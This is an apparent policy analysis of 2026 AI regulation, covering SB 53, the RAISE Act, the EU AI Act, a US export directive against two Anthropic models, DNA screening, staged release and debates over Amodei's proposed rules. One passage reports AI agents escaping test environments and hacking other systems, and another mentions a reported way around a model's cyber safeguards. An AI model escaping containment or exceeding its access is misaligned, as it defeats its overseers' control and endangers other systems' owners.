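The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

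| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act (most powerful models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Computing operations used in training | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

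The largest EU fine for a company with a turnover of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion. A $1 million fine would hardly affect such a company, so the American laws depend more on publicity and companies' concern for their reputation.

People can support the two state laws without agreeing much about when AI could enable catastrophic attacks. Those who expect AI-enabled attacks to stay rare for decades can see the laws as a low-burden way to find out if they are wrong. The laws would also give useful information, but little protection, to someone who thinks AI already gives attackers dangerous help. The EU's powers suit people who are unsure, because the Commission can leave them unused until a model looks dangerous, but they are of little use unless it has staff who can recognise such a model in time.

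The Commission may soon use its powers for the first time. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the EU has much less power over a model before its release than afterwards.

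The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator. It had not become law as of July, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

### The export-control directive of June 2026

The US government took its strongest action so far under export-control powers rather than an AI law. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including those employed by Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic nevertheless disabled both models for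 every customer to make sure it complied.

The US government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company believed that officials had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. It said that a demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all releases of leading models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but it is fair to ask what officials were comparing Fable 5 with. If other available models gave the same help, withdrawing this one would have made little difference to an attacker.

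The Commerce Department lifted the export restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

The directive makes sense only if the danger was already present, since Fable 5 was in public use. It also shows that a government can act against a closed model within hours if it has the legal power, although a similar order could not have recalled an open-weight model. The directive gave companies no published threshold, so they could not tell what would trigger another order. Anthropic said it supports a power to block unsafe releases but wants a law that sets out a transparent process based on technical facts.

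### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

People with very different views about AI support DNA screening. Stewart reports in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that most suppliers belong to a consortium whose members check both orders and customers. But membership is voluntary, and the rules differ between countries. Screening also flags many harmless orders, which are expensive to review, so a supplier that skips the checks can save money and gain an advantage over more careful competitors.

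In 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote a framework under which researchers with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. According to the free-market think tank AEI, his executive order also called for enforcement mechanisms and a strategy to cover purchases made without federal money. The deadline passed in August 2025 without a new framework, and the existing requirement lapsed. The government had not intended this gap, since the order was meant to strengthen the rule and the administration had supported screening again in its AI Action Plan that July.

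Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, then proposed the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would direct the Commerce Department to write screening rules for all suppliers, whether or not their customers have federal funding. Suppliers would have to screen orders, verify customers' identities and undergo audits. Fines could reach $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would also create a programme for testing rules and standards.

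The senators introduced the bill on 29 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. PolicyRisk's summary lists it as "introduced," the first stage of the legislative process. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to start again.

The bill's supporters give different reasons. Rocco reports in *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, is concerned that AI makes it easier to design and obtain dangerous sequences. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) emphasises that many leading American companies already meet the proposed standards, and that the bill would support research as well as public safety. AEI sees universal screening as a way to protect the American biotechnology industry.

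Screening also works against attackers who don't use AI, so the case for it does not depend on when AI becomes dangerous. People who expect that soon have an additional reason to support screening. The slow progress in Washington is therefore hard to blame on disagreement over timelines.

An American law would still not bind suppliers in other countries, and a state weapons programme could make its own DNA. Screening also has to keep up with AI design tools. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the think tank CSIS, recommends a standard system that assesses what a sequence does, instead of relying only on lists of known dangers. It also recommends that Congress fund the two federal bodies that do much of the technical work, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration had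 proposed cutting both budgets.

### Giving defenders access first

The closest equivalent in cybersecurity is to give defenders a powerful model before anyone else can use it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026, through Project Glasswing. About two months later, it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards.

Unlike DNA screening, staged release depends on a fairly precise belief about timing. The model has to be dangerous enough to justify keeping it from most users, and competitors have to be far enough behind for defenders to benefit. Defenders would gain almost nothing if a rival released an equally capable model the following week. If no rival could match the model for ten years, defenders would have plenty of time, but ordinary users would go without its benefits for much longer than necessary.

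Some of the people GovAI surveyed warned that even a head start of several months may be too short, because fixes come long after flaws are discovered.

No law required a staged release, so Anthropic chose who took part and how long the restriction lasted. A company has good reason to include the makers of widely used software, whose patches protect many people, but less reason to include a small water company or a foreign hospital. A government could require developers to offer such organisations access, but it would also have to help the organisations use the model and fix the flaws they found with it.

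### How much warning regulators get

When a closed model shows a dangerous new ability, regulators have some time before anyone can download a model with the same ability. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about 3 months on average, on an index that combines many benchmarks. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open-weight ones, had trailed the leading American models by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

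If these averages applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between July and November 2026. But the averages describe general ability, and the gap can vary by skill. Mythos Preview was unusually good at exploiting software flaws, so open-weight developers may need longer to match it at hacking than on ordinary benchmarks. Both estimates also predate Mythos, and a regulator would need newer measurements specific to biology and hacking.

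A gap of three to seven months is long enough to install many patches, improve the safeguards on a closed model or issue an emergency order, but far too short to pass a law and set up an inspection system. If a national DNA-screening system takes three years to build, a regulator who starts only when a closed model shows the dangerous ability will finish 29 to 33 months after an open-weight model matches it.

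Regulators would get more warning if they learned about a model before its release. A company may use a new model internally for weeks or months first, and SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. An early report could give regulators those extra weeks or months, but the total warning would still be less than three years.

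The developer of a leading closed model could also release its weights, or a thief could steal them. In either case, the regulator might get no warning. Relying on the gap therefore makes sense only if companies keep their strongest models closed and secure.

### The argument over stronger rules

Most of the US government's recent agreements with AI companies have been voluntary. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's companies, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signatories endorsed outside auditors, independent board committees, systems that block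 cyberattacks, and internal controls that track models' abilities in areas such as biology. The companies had already adopted several of these practices.

An agreement without penalties can work if every important company keeps to it, or if the danger is far enough away for governments to correct failures later. Dario Amodei, who signed the accord for Anthropic, argued two months later that a single company breaking it could put the public at risk, and that only a law could ensure that every company complied.

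Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for such a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in detail:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a leading model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for biological, cyber and other security risks, and the government could block training or release.
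- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one.
- The law would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

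People with very different forecasts could accept the proposals for assessments and testing, because the government would block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk. The waiting period and the limit on the pace of progress depend on the belief that AI is improving too quickly for developers and governments to keep up. Someone who expects biological attacks to stay rare for decades, because they require laboratory skill and few people have a motive, would see little benefit in slowing every leading developer to reduce biological risk. That person might still support a delay to give cyber defenders more time.

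Amodei rejects a complete pause as both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first. Even the shorter delays he proposes could let competitors outside the law's reach catch up, since a 90-day wait is about as long as Epoch AI's lower estimate of the open-weight gap. He therefore proposes combining the rules with stricter controls on chip exports to China, limits on remote access to data centres and better protection against theft.

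David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. He argued that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses use. In October, he had made a similar objection to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks warned that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

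He has a point that a fixed limit could eventually cover start-ups. A start-up that used 10²⁴ operations this year and tripled the amount each year would pass 10²⁵ in a little over two years, even if the leading companies were by then using far more. Legislators could raise the limit over time or exempt companies with low revenue. SB 53, for example, applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates have long warned about smaller models too, especially those that users can download and modify. An exemption for start-ups could therefore leave out some of the models that are hardest to control after release.

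Other critics think Amodei's proposals leave too much to the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to an earlier version in September. He agreed that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to have outsiders write and enforce the rules, but it does not show whether a particular rule would reduce the danger.

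Congress had passed no new AI safety law by early December. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and have promised to make the subject a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might be willing to cooperate on safety.

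Before the June directive and the elections, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel gave a median forecast of a 25% chance that a major government would restrict an AI system's first public release by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. Forecasters who expected an early restriction thought that Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview showed that dangerous abilities had arrived, and that the EU might act first. Those who expected a later one thought that companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.
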